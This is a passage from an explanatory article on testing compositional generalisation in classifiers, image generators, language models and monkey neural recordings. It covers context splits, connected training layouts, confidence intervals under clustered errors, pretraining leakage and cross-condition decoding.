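| Red circle (pair A) | 70.8% | 70.7% | 93.5% | 55.4% |
| Yellow triangle (pair A) | 56.7% | 83.8% | 88.7% | 67.0% |
| Green circle (pair B) | 41.9% | 74.3% | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Blue triangle (pair B) | 0.2% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 29.5% |

The other columns come from a probe designed to locate the fault. It freezes all of a fully trained network except the output layer, which it replaces with a new one trained on mixed labels. Ordinary training had given 0%, but with the new output layer the same network reached 70% or more on three of the four held-out combinations. The network had therefore already separated colour from shape well enough, but the old output layer did not use that separation.

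The blue triangle was still at 10.4%, so *Complexity Induction* attributes its failure to the internal representation. That is plausible but not certain, because the new output layer also learned from the letter-based weights, which differ between combinations and might favour some of them.

The false labels were meant to improve the representation itself. Before the probe, the network trained on extra copies of images, each with a wrong label that shared a word with the right one. This raised accuracy on all four combinations. Random wrong labels lowered accuracy on three combinations but raised it on the blue triangle from 10.4% to 29.5%, which means that much of the gain on that combination did not depend on the shared words. Training with the shared-word labels also lasted 200 passes through the data instead of 50, which may have contributed to the gains.

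Pairs A and B have the same layout. Each is a circle and a triangle in different colours, and renaming the colours turns one pair into the other. Both leave a connected set of ten training combinations. But with mixed labels throughout, average accuracy was 64% on pair A and 21% on pair B. Counting contexts could not have predicted this difference. It must come from the particular colours and shapes or their names. There are 36 pairs with this layout, so these two give only a rough idea of how much accuracy varies.

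### Five draws for an image generator

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, 2026) found that accuracy depended much less on the choice of training contexts. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. Their model takes the shape and colour to draw as two separate inputs. An image counts as correct only if simple measurements show that both its shape and its colour are right.

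One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, with 16 of the 32 combinations for training. Five models were each trained on a separate random draw of 16 combinations. Four of them classified every image of the held-out combinations correctly, and the fifth classified 87.5% correctly. Three models were then trained on a single choice of combinations with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and other random steps. Their accuracy ranged from 68.8% to 100%, so the results varied more between seeds than between choices of combinations.

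Sethi and colleagues conclude that how many combinations are held out matters more than which ones. Average accuracy was 38.4% with 8 of the 32 combinations in training and 100% with 24.

They repeated the experiment with grids of other sizes, always with about 15,000 training images in total. The table also lists the smallest number of combinations that could form a connected layout.

| Shapes and colours | Training combinations | Minimum for a connected layout | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
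|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 11 | 38.4% |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 15 | 42.0% |
| 4 and 16 | 16 | 19 | 59.1% |
| 4 and 8 | 16 | 11 | 89.6% |
| 8 and 16 | 32 | 23 | 100% |
| 4 and 8 | 24 | 11 | 100% |
| 8 and 8 | 32 | 15 | 100% |

In the five remaining settings, which had between 32 and 96 training combinations, accuracy was also 100%. Of the three settings with the lowest scores, two had no possible connected choice of training combinations, and the third had only one more combination than a connected choice needs. This fits the theory for additive rules, although an image is not a sum of a colour and a shape. The researchers attribute the pattern to the number of training combinations that include each shape, and every setting where that number averaged six or more reached 100%. Twelve settings are too few to tell these explanations apart.

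With totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 images, accuracy rose as the researchers spread the images over more combinations, but more images per combination gave no consistent gain. In another experiment on the 4 by 8 grid, models trained on 11 combinations with only about 3,400 images got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 94% of the time. Models trained on 8 combinations with 15,000 images got both right only 38.4% of the time, and the stricter scoring is not enough to explain the gap. The comparison of ATIS and SNIPS supports the same conclusion.

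### Why the two studies differ

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect how much the choice can matter.

Sethi and colleagues accepted only draws in which every shape and every colour occurred. On a 4 by 8 grid with 16 training combinations, more than 99% of such draws are connected, so their five draws almost certainly included no badly connected one. They did not repeat the draws with 8 combinations, where accuracy was low and the choice of combinations could have made more difference. Four of the five scores were also at the maximum, so any differences between those draws would not show.

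Five random draws of training contexts can also easily miss a problem. If one choice in five led to poor accuracy, five draws would miss all the bad ones about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The models also had different tasks. The generator received colour and shape separately, whereas the classifier in *Complexity Induction* had to find them in the pixels and then choose an output that had never been correct in training. The generator also trained on 15,000 images in each setting, with hundreds of examples of every training combination. The accuracy of a text classifier trained on ten messages per context might depend more on which contexts are chosen, but neither study tested this.

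Some pairs of slots are harder than others, whichever combinations are used for training. Camposampiero and colleagues found that most of their classifiers had trouble with new combinations of shape and size, and Sethi and colleagues' image generators had trouble with the same pair. When trained on 75% of the combinations, the generators produced the right shape in 94% of images but the right size in only 72%. Two thirds of the size errors came from triangles of one particular radius, which the generators made about 8% too large. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the same radius means something different for a circle and a triangle, which would be an interaction between the slots.

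### Few-shot image classification with new alphabets and people

Few-shot image classification uses a related kind of split. In a typical task, a model gets one or five labelled images of each of five new classes and has to classify further images of them. It has already practised on many similar tasks with other classes. A common method, MAML, uses this practice to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps.

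Perrett, Masullo and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning with Context-Agnostic Initialisations*, pointed out that practice tasks and test tasks often have more in common than they should. In Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the standard split puts some characters of an alphabet in the practice tasks and others in the test tasks. In Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the practice tasks include 12 breeds of dog and the test tasks include three more. They made new splits in which each alphabet, broad object category or main bird colour appears in the practice tasks or the test tasks, but not both.

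They call these properties contexts, but each is a single value of one slot. The alphabets in the test set never appear in training, so coverage fails, and the splits test new values rather than new combinations. The table shows results for MAML and an improved version, MAML++, on Mini-ImageNet and CUB, a set of bird photographs.

| Dataset and method | One image per class, original split | One image per class, new split | Five images per class, original split | Five images per class, new split |
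|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 48.3% | 41.1% | 64.3% | 56.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML++ | 52.0% | 40.1% | 68.1% | 60.1% |
| CUB, MAML | 42.5% | 37.7% | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| CUB, MAML++ | 38.7% | 42.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points on Mini-ImageNet, but in one case on CUB it rose by 3.5 points. The two splits have different test classes, so part of any change may come from how hard those classes are.

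On Omniglot, Perrett and colleagues also varied the number of alphabets. With one example of each of 20 characters, MAML scored 61.4% with five alphabets in total (four for training and one for testing) and 87.5% with 50. More alphabets also meant more characters, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more contexts from the effect of more samples. The scores are averages over ten random splits, which is good practice, but they do not show how much accuracy varied between splits.

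Their last experiment does give a result for each context. A model estimates from video of people's daily activities how much energy they use, and the researchers held out each of ten people in turn. Without adjustment to the new person, the squared error averaged 2.13 and ranged from 0.88 to 7.50 across people. Excluding the person with the highest error would have reduced the average to 1.53.

Results by person are also useful for comparing methods. One proposed form of training discourages a network from encoding who is in the video. It reduced the average error of an existing few-shot method from 2.01 to 1.40. Almost half of the total improvement came from one person, but the error fell for nine of the ten people, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

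### Examples in prompts and small tables

A language model that learns from examples in its prompt sees only a few, so the choice of examples can matter a great deal. In *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a set of tests called CoFe and found that this choice easily changed performance on new combinations. The best examples were similar in structure to the test case, different from one another, and individually simple. The examples also had to cover the structures needed for the answer, even though the model had already trained on a large amount of text.

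In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) prompted a model to translate questions into small programs. For each prompt, they chose a varied set of examples that together covered all the parts the program would need. The usual approach is to choose the examples most similar to the question, but no example is similar enough when the program has a new structure. Choosing examples for coverage substantially improved results on three datasets.

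Both studies varied which structures occurred among the examples, so they are evidence about the choice of contexts and not just the choice of samples. The models are from 2022 and 2023, and current ones may depend less on the examples. But *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to put eight items in order when all the examples in the prompt were shorter, and it got none of 24 cases right, even with two attempts at each. The examples in that test lacked a value (length 8) rather than a combination of values.

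TabPFN is a model that reads a set of labelled rows and classifies new ones without further training. Abdullah (2026), in *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets*, uses "context" to mean this set of labelled rows, not a combination of slot values. Abdullah drew 20 random contexts at each of several sizes from 15 small datasets and measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

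With 16 training rows from a diabetes dataset, AUC ranged from 0.503 to 0.839 depending on which rows were drawn, so the same method could look useless or fairly good. The standard deviation was 12.9% of the average with 16 rows and 1.3% with 256. Variation fell as the number of rows increased on all 15 datasets.

Abdullah then tested what makes a set of rows good. Among random draws, sets whose averages were close to those of the full data did better. But when Abdullah deliberately chose 128 rows to match those averages, AUC on the diabetes data fell to 0.488, compared with 0.859 for random rows, because the chosen rows were too similar to one another. Across all the datasets, the spread of the rows predicted AUC, while how well they matched the averages did not. After adjusting for the averages, however, Abdullah found a positive relationship between spread and AUC on only nine of the 15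 datasets.

At 128 rows, two more complicated ways of choosing varied rows did about as well as random choice, because that many random rows are likely to be varied anyway. The same isn't true of seven contexts, where a random choice misses at least one value half of the time.

### Separating contexts, samples and seeds

A few-shot score depends on the choice of training contexts, the samples drawn from them and the random seed. To measure how much each contributes, a designer has to vary them separately.

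It helps to fix the test contexts before varying the training contexts. Otherwise, each new choice of training contexts also changes the test, and a score may fall only because the new test is harder. Both *Complexity Induction* and the five draws of Sethi and colleagues have this weakness because they test on whatever contexts are missing from training. In the support data, the designer could keep the original four held-out contexts for the test, which leaves 792 ways to choose seven training contexts from the other twelve. Of these, 384 (48%) are connected.

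Suppose the designer draws ten of these choices at random and trains three classifiers on each, with the same messages but different seeds. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the ten average scores includes some variation from the seeds, because each average comes from only three runs. The variance due to the contexts is therefore roughly

variance of the averages − (variance between seeds) / 3.

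If the averages of three runs have a standard deviation of 12 points, and individual runs on the same choice of contexts have one of 9 points, the variance left after removing the variation between runs is 144 − 81/3 = 117, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. Most of the variation between the averages would then come from the contexts. To separate the effect of the samples from that of the contexts, the designer can draw new messages from the same contexts and again train with several seeds.

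We can do the calculation roughly with the results of Sethi and colleagues. Accuracy has a variance of about 31 across their five draws of contexts and about 325 across the three seeds. Each draw had only one run, so the estimated variance due to the contexts is 31 − 325. Since a variance cannot be negative, the best estimate is zero. With so few runs, though, a real effect of several points could easily go unnoticed.

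Seeds can matter even when every model scores the same on familiar data. In another experiment by Sethi and colleagues, ten models trained on the same set of angles all scored 100% on those angles and on angles in between, but their scores on angles outside the training range varied from 32% to 100%. A designer who trained only one model could have reached very different conclusions about performance outside that range, depending on the seed.

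Repeated random splits of the samples do not replace these steps. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) recommend randomly dividing a small labelled set into training and validation data several times, then reporting the mean and standard deviation. With 64 labelled texts and four repetitions, the standard deviations were between about 1 and 5 points, depending on the task. Because the divisions were random, these figures do not measure how accuracy would change with other contexts.

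Zheng and colleagues also tried splitting the texts into two dissimilar clusters, one for training and one for validation, which is closer to a context split. Validation scores correlated less strongly with test scores than they did with repeated random splits, averaging 0.57 instead of 0.72. But their test data was not meant to contain new contexts, so the result does not count against validating on new contexts when the test contains them too.

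### How much four test contexts can tell

The samples in a test context tend to be right or wrong together, because a classifier that generalizes incorrectly to a combination will get most of its samples wrong. The scores of 87.5% and 68.8% for the image generator are what one would expect if each combination's samples were all right or all wrong. There were 16 held-out combinations with 20 images each, and the scores match 14 and 11 correct combinations out of 16.

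Statisticians measure this with the within-context correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the samples in a context are always right or wrong together. With *m* samples in each context, a test with *n* samples in total is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent samples. This number is called the effective sample size. The support test has 40 messages in four contexts. If *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 7.3.

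| Test contexts | Messages per context | Total messages | Effective sample size (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 29.1 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Writing a hundred times as many messages for the same four contexts would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 4 / 0.5 = 8. Doubling the number of contexts would double the effective sample size.

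Suppose the classifier gets 10, 10, 9 and 3 messages right in the four contexts, for an accuracy of 80%. The usual estimate of *ρ* from these results is about 0.56, close to the 0.5 assumed above. The 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true accuracy in 95% of repetitions of the test, depends greatly on the method:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat the 40 messages as independent | 68% to 92% |
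| Use the effective sample size of 7.3 | 51% to 100% |
| Resample whole contexts | 48% to 100% |
| Treat the four context scores as the data (*t*-interval) | 26% to 100% |

The designer resamples whole contexts by drawing four from the four with replacement, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averaging their scores. The designer repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Resampling individual messages instead would reproduce the narrow interval in the top row. With only four contexts, even resampling whole contexts tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because it can't include a context worse than the worst of the four. The *t*-interval allows for this uncertainty, but it assumes that context scores follow a bell curve, and the scores here (10, 10, 9 and 3) hardly resemble one. The four individual scores are more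 informative than any of these intervals.

The wide intervals apply when the test contexts are a sample from a larger set. The support data has only sixteen contexts, so the designer can hold out each one once and remove most of this uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from the messages, the seeds and how the designer grouped the contexts into hold-outs.

### Choosing contexts to label

A company that can afford to label messages from only a few contexts can pick the contexts at random, require coverage, or require a connected layout.

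Choosing training contexts at random works well when the sample includes most of the grid. Ten of the sixteen contexts form a connected layout 93% of the time, but seven do so only 36% of the time. Checking each sample for coverage and redrawing those that fail raises the rate to 71% with seven contexts and 93% with eight. The check is simple, so there is little reason to skip it.

A company can also guarantee a connected layout by adding one context at a time. Each new context shares one value with a context already in the set and adds one new value. After seven contexts, all eight values are present and connected. An eighth can close the chain into a ring, which stays connected even if one context turns out to be unusable, for example because its messages are ambiguous.

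A random sample of messages may cover only a few contexts, because some combinations are far more common than others in an ordinary inbox. Uselis and colleagues note that even in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images, combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur. The company may have to search for messages from rare contexts or have somebody write them.

If each label records only whether a message is urgent, some connected layouts are much better than others. For example, the seven contexts in which severity or deadline pressure is 0 are connected, but their labels determine the labels of only five of the other nine contexts, even if the company assumes that higher scores never make a message less urgent. The four contexts with scores of 1 or 2 in both slots remain undetermined.

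The company can do better by choosing each context after seeing the previous label. It starts with severity 0 and deadline pressure 3. If a context is urgent, the company lowers the deadline pressure by one. Otherwise, it raises the severity by one.

| Step | Severity | Deadline pressure | Label | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | urgent | lower the deadline pressure |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | not urgent | raise the severity |
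| 3 | 1 | 2 | urgent | lower the deadline pressure |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | not urgent | raise the severity |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | urgent | lower the deadline pressure |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | not urgent | raise the severity |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | urgent | stop |

These seven contexts form a connected layout, and their labels determine the labels of the other nine. For example, severity 0 with deadline pressure 3 is urgent, so every higher severity with that deadline pressure must be urgent too. This reasoning holds for any rule, additive or not, under which higher scores never make a message less urgent.

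A classifier that reads only the messages does not have this information, so it may still get some of the nine wrong. The nine also make a poor test, because the search follows the boundary between urgent and not urgent, where messages are hardest to classify. This puts the hard contexts in training and leaves the easier ones for testing. A company that wants to measure accuracy as well as train a good classifier should therefore set aside its test contexts before starting the search.

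## What is still held out when the classifier uses a pretrained model

A company with 120 labelled messages will probably run them through a large language model and train only a probe on the model's internal representations, rather than train a network from scratch. A context split then holds back less than it appears to. The probe gets no labels for messages with severity 1 and deadline pressure 3, but the language model's training text probably includes many complaints about a small fault just before a deadline, including some that call the fault urgent.

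How much pretraining helps depends on what the pretraining data contained. If the data contained the values only separately, the test still uses combinations that are new to the model. If it also contained the combination being tested, the model may have learned a representation specific to that combination. If it contained something like the label as well, the probe may hardly need the twelve training contexts.

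The split controls only what the probe has encountered, so the language model's earlier exposure matters for any claim that the system can handle combinations it has never encountered. A company that only wants to know how its system will do on kinds of message it has no labels for can ignore that exposure, because the same language model will process next month's messages.

The designer can ask the language model to label the 40 test messages without any labelled examples. If it gets 38 right, a probe's score of 39 is little evidence that the probe learned the rule from the training contexts. The designer can also replace the rule with one that nobody would write about, such as giving a message label A if its severity is at least as high as its deadline pressure. The probe then has to learn the rule from the training contexts, although the representation still comes from pretraining.

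### Combinations in the pretraining data

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls the problem combination leakage and argues that it grows with the amount of pretraining text. Few people outside the developer can list what a large model was trained on, so most of the evidence is indirect.

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied bindings, which attach an attribute to an object, as in "red cube". They first used synthetic data, where they knew which bindings were new. Nine versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, did best when training had included all the bindings in a test item and worst when it had included none.

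They then compared three existing benchmarks with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs used as a proxy for the data used to adapt CLIP. In one benchmark, ARO VG-A, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with its attributes swapped. The correct captions matched bindings in COCO 79.8% of the time, and the wrong ones 41.8%. If these are shares of captions, a program could pick whichever caption has a match, guess when both or neither do, and be right 69% of the time without looking at the image.

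Only 1.2% of the samples had no match, so very few tested entirely new bindings. When Peng and colleagues kept only samples in which all or none of the bindings matched, the correct caption could no longer gain an advantage from familiarity, and the ranking of the methods changed.

A pretrained model's exposure to a combination is also a matter of degree. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) relates accuracy to how strongly two words are associated in the pretraining data. A rare combination and an absent one may be about equally hard, but a split into seen and unseen combinations puts them in different groups.

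*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that earlier exposure to the new combinations is hard to rule out and uses a random split as an indirect check. Models did much better on the random split than on the one with new combinations, so any earlier exposure had not made the new combinations as easy as the familiar ones. Equal scores would have been inconclusive, because the models could have either generalised perfectly or already trained on the combinations.

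### Invented words and other remedies

One remedy is to use words that cannot have been in the pretraining data. Researchers tried this in 2022 with COGS, a test in which a program translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns, such as "hedgehog", appear only as the subject of a sentence in the training set and as the object in the test set. Using these nouns as objects is new to a network trained only on COGS, but hardly new to T5, a language model pretrained on a huge collection of web pages.

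The researchers replaced these nouns with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none occurred in T5's pretraining text. Overall accuracy on the test fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. In a second version, they replaced the nouns with new symbols whose internal vectors started as random numbers. The table below gives accuracy on sentences with the replaced nouns, first in the role they had in training and then in a new one.

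| Form of the noun | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English word | 97% | 96% |
| Invented string of letters | 70% to 78% | 74% to 80% |
| New symbol with a random vector | 79% | 37% |

The invented strings were about as hard for T5 in familiar roles as in new ones. Unfamiliar strings seem to be difficult for it anywhere, so the drop from 83% is poor evidence that T5 had been relying on earlier exposure to the combinations. The random symbols provide better evidence, because accuracy was 42 points lower in new roles than in familiar ones. But a random vector is unlike any that T5 processed in pretraining, so part of this gap may also come from the unusual input.

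*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and found that replacing words sharply reduced the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining. This confirms that a test with ordinary words can favour pretrained models. A designer who uses invented words should also test them in familiar combinations, to control for the difficulty of the words.

Synthetic images have a similar limit, because image generators also learn from collections of images. They can produce combinations that are rare in photographs, but *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* warns that they may do poorly on uncommon requests, so some errors could come from the image rather than the classifier. Checking the pretraining data directly avoids this problem, but it requires access to the data, and a word search can miss synonyms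 and anything in an image that the caption leaves out.

Xu and colleagues show a language model a complete dataset, with nothing held out, and ask it to write a program that reproduces the data. Each of the 16 inputs is a string of four letters, with two options for each letter, and each output is a 4 by 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter determines four cells. A program that uses this pattern needs a table with 40 entries, while one that stores every case needs 320. The score runs from 100 for the short table to 0 for the long one, with a penalty for errors.

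OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 57.1 when it controlled a block, 27.3 for a column and 0.7 for randomly chosen cells. The rule has the same structure in all four cases, so the score also depends on how easily a model can detect the arrangement. This method avoids having to decide which combinations are new, but it measures how compactly a model can describe data it has seen in full, not whether it can classify a new context correctly.

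### Cross-condition generalisation performance

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because a monkey has usually seen every stimulus many times by the time they analyse a recording. They can still hold out some stimuli when training a *decoder*, a probe that predicts a variable such as colour from the activity of recorded neurons. *Cross-condition generalisation performance* is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions absent from its training. A condition here corresponds to a context, and a trial (one presentation of the stimuli) corresponds to a sample.

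*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains the measure with red and blue circles and triangles. A decoder learns to tell red circles from red triangles and is then tested on blue ones. It succeeds if the change in neural activity from circle to triangle is roughly the same for both colours.

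*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) used the measure with two colours, two shapes and two widths, which give eight conditions. The table compares the paper's two procedures for decoding colour.

| Step | Ordinary cross-validation over trials | Cross-condition generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Group the data | Pool the trials of all eight conditions | Separate the four conditions of one colour from the four of the other |
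| Divide the data | Put a random half of the trials in each set | Put two conditions of each colour in each set |
| Train the decoder | Use trials from all eight conditions | Use trials from four conditions |
| Test the decoder | Use other trials from the same eight conditions | Use trials from the other four conditions |
| Repeat | Swap the halves, make ten random divisions and average | Average over all 36 divisions |

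There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions for each colour, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible choices in total. The left-hand procedure is a sample split, and the right-hand one is a context split.

The 36 divisions test different things, though. In four, all the training conditions share one shape or one width, so coverage fails and the test uses a new value. In another four, colour and shape (or colour and width) always go together in training, and the pairing is reversed in the test. A decoder could then learn shape instead of colour and get every test condition wrong. Even if the neurons represented colour and shape along separate directions, training would not favour colour if both signals were equally strong. The other 28 divisions have neither problem.

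*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) treats accuracy from ordinary cross-validation as the best case. If a variable has the same format in every condition, a decoder trained on half the conditions should do as well as one trained on all of them. The difference between the ordinary and cross-condition scores is therefore more informative than the cross-condition score alone.

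The difference can be large. In one of the two monkeys that Fascianelli and colleagues studied, a decoder could read the current rule from neural activity, but the rule's cross-condition score was at chance while the cue was on the screen. The score for the cue's shape was high. In the other monkey, the rule had a high score and the shape was at chance. Both monkeys were equally accurate at the task, but their reaction times varied with the shape in the first monkey and with the rule in the second.

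### Two macaques learning exclusive-or

Wójcik and colleagues recorded from two macaques as they learned a rule from scratch. The animals saw a blue or green stimulus, followed by a square or a diamond. Only a blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward. This rule is an exclusive-or, so neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward. The width of the shape was irrelevant.

The first experiment covered 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. On average, one monkey completed about 238 trials of each condition and the other about 105. The researchers divided the sessions into four stages of learning.

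They first simulated two ways neurons could represent the task. If each neuron responds to a random mixture of colour, shape and their interaction, a linear decoder can read all three in ordinary cross-validation, but every cross-condition score is at chance. If the neurons respond only to the interaction, its cross-condition score is as high as possible, while the scores for colour and shape fall below chance. For example, a decoder trained on squares can use the reward signal to tell blue from green, but for diamonds the same signal corresponds to the opposite colour.

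The recordings moved from the first pattern towards the second. Between the first and last stages, ordinary decoding got worse for colour (*P* = 0.029), shape (*P* < 0.001) and width (*P* = 0.032), but did not detectably change for the interaction (*P* = 0.813). The cross-condition score for the interaction rose strongly (*P* < 0.001). Ordinary cross-validation would therefore not have revealed the change in how the neurons represented the rule.

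The researchers noted that the rise could also reflect the animals expecting a reward or preparing to move. They therefore added pink and khaki stimuli, which had the same roles as blue and green, and recorded 356 neurons. This time they analysed activity before the shape appeared, when the animals could not yet predict the reward. They trained decoders on one pair of colours and tested them on the other.

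Ordinary decoding of a colour's role did not change detectably with learning (*P* = 0.595), but decoding across the two pairs improved (*P* = 0.023) and reached the level of ordinary decoding by the end. The correlation between individual neurons' preferences for the two pairs rose from −0.15 (not statistically significant) to 0.37 for colour, and from 0.15 to 0.48 for shape.

The second experiment is stronger evidence for a shared format because it removes the reward as an explanation. It often tested the decoder on new values, such as pink and khaki after training on blue and green, but none of the colours were new to the monkeys by the last stage. The score measures how the monkeys' neurons organised familiar conditions, just as a probe on a pretrained model measures how the model represents combinations it may have seen before.

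### The same measure in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the measure to language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. In each trial, the model responded to one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", with "left" or "right" and received $25, $5 or nothing. From time to time, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that stores a separate answer for each word has to relearn all four, whereas one that detects the reversal can change all its answers after one mistake.

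The researchers sorted sessions by whether the model did better than chance on the first trial after such a mistake. They then trained a linear decoder on two of the words to tell which of the two rules was in force, and tested it on the other two words.

| | Sessions with rapid switching | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding of the rule | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| Decoding of the rule for other words | 85.0% | 75.4% |
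| Shortfall | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |

In sessions with rapid switching, the model's internal state indicated the rule more clearly and in almost the same format for every word. In both kinds of session, a decoder could tell the words apart almost perfectly under either rule, so the difference was specific to the rule.

Two further experiments changed the models. Additional training on similar sequences increased the share of sessions with rapid switching from 16.2% to 76.1%. It also raised the cross-condition score for the rule, now measured with a different grouping of the conditions, from 59.1% to 66.6%. Ordinary decoding rose more, from 75.0% to 86.9%, so the gap between the two grew from 15.9 points to 20.3. By Johnston and Fusi's standard, the rule became easier to decode, but its format did not come closer to the best case. By a separate measure, however, the directions for the rule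 became more parallel.

In the other experiment, Zeng and Wang trained models only to make those directions parallel, not to predict the sequences. The share of sessions with rapid switching rose to 43.2%. This is better evidence that the format matters than a correlation between sessions would be. But the training had to use each internal state's condition, so it may also have taught the models something about the task.

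Because the words were invented, the models could not have learned answers for them in pretraining. The general idea of a rule that reverses is common in ordinary text, so the models could still have learned that.

### When a representation has to be a sum

A representation that is a sum of one vector per slot value has the same format for each value in every context, because changing a value always adds the same vector. The earlier results on connected layouts show why such a sum helps with new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, their paper from 2026, Uselis and colleagues ask when it is also necessary. They consider a fixed representation and a linear classifier for each slot, and define three requirements:

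- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some region of the representation space to which the classifiers assign that combination.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers name every value correctly in all combinations.
- **Stability:** for any given input, classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

The proof applies to *k* slots with two values each and to classifiers trained by gradient descent with a standard loss. It covers two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first permits any set of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the grid. The second permits any set of *k* + 1 combinations in which one combination differs from each of the others in exactly one slot. With three slots, a training set has five of the eight combinations under the first rule and four under the second.

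If all three requirements hold, the representation must be a sum of one vector per value, and the direction from one value of a slot to the other must be at right angles to the corresponding directions for the other slots. Conversely, any representation with both properties meets all three requirements.

A small example shows where the right angles come from. Suppose a model represents four kinds of image as points in a plane:

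| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| **Blue** | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.6) |

The representation is an exact sum, since changing red to blue always adds (1, 0) and changing a circle to a square always adds (−0.8, 0.6), but these two directions are not at right angles. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training points. If the blue square is missing from training, that boundary is a vertical line at 0.5. The blue square's horizontal coordinate is 0.2, so the classifier calls it red. If the red square is missing instead, the classifier labels it correctly.

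When the squares are at (0, 1) and (1, 1), the directions are at right angles. The boundary is then the same no matter which image is missing, and the classifier is always correct.

The stability requirement forces the angles to be exactly right angles. If the squares were at (−0.3, 0.95) and (0.7, 0.95), the classifier would still name the missing image correctly in all four cases, but the boundary would depend on which image was missing. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. The theorem describes what a fixed representation needs for every permitted split to lead to the same answers with the same confidence, so it does not imply that every classifier with a perfect score on one context split has a linear and orthogonal representation.

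They then measured how close pretrained models come to this ideal. They tested versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from captioned images), mainly on three datasets with known slots. They first removed directions in the representations that the probes did not use and put the rest on a common scale. Sums of one vector per value then explained between 40% and 60% of the variation in the representations, compared with between 12% and 42% for random baselines.

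They measured the angles with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity between directions from different slots was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Similarity between directions from the same slot was about 0.53 to 0.55. In the pretrained models, directions from different slots were therefore fairly close to right angles, but a large part of the models' representations was not a sum.

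Finally, the researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on another 10%. Models whose representations were closer to a sum were more accurate on the new combinations. This supports the theory, but the models also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could both bring the representations closer to a sum and raise accuracy. The combinations were new to the probes, but the pretrained models may have trained on similar images. Even so, Uselis and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining does not make up for a lack of variety in the combinations used to train the probe.

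### Quantum circuits and CLIP

Two studies with small datasets compare CLIP with models that build a caption's meaning from its parts. *Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits* (Hawashin, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses images of two shapes side by side, drawn from cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. A model has to choose between a correct caption, such as "cube left cone", and the same caption with "right" in place of "left", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The dataset has 24 captions with 20 images each, and the test captions do not appear in training.

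A variational quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on quantum bits. Training tunes the angles of these operations, much like the weights of a neural network. The circuit for a caption combines parts for its two nouns and its relation according to the caption's grammar. The image input is either the vector that CLIP produces or a hand-written code that lists the left shape and then the right one.

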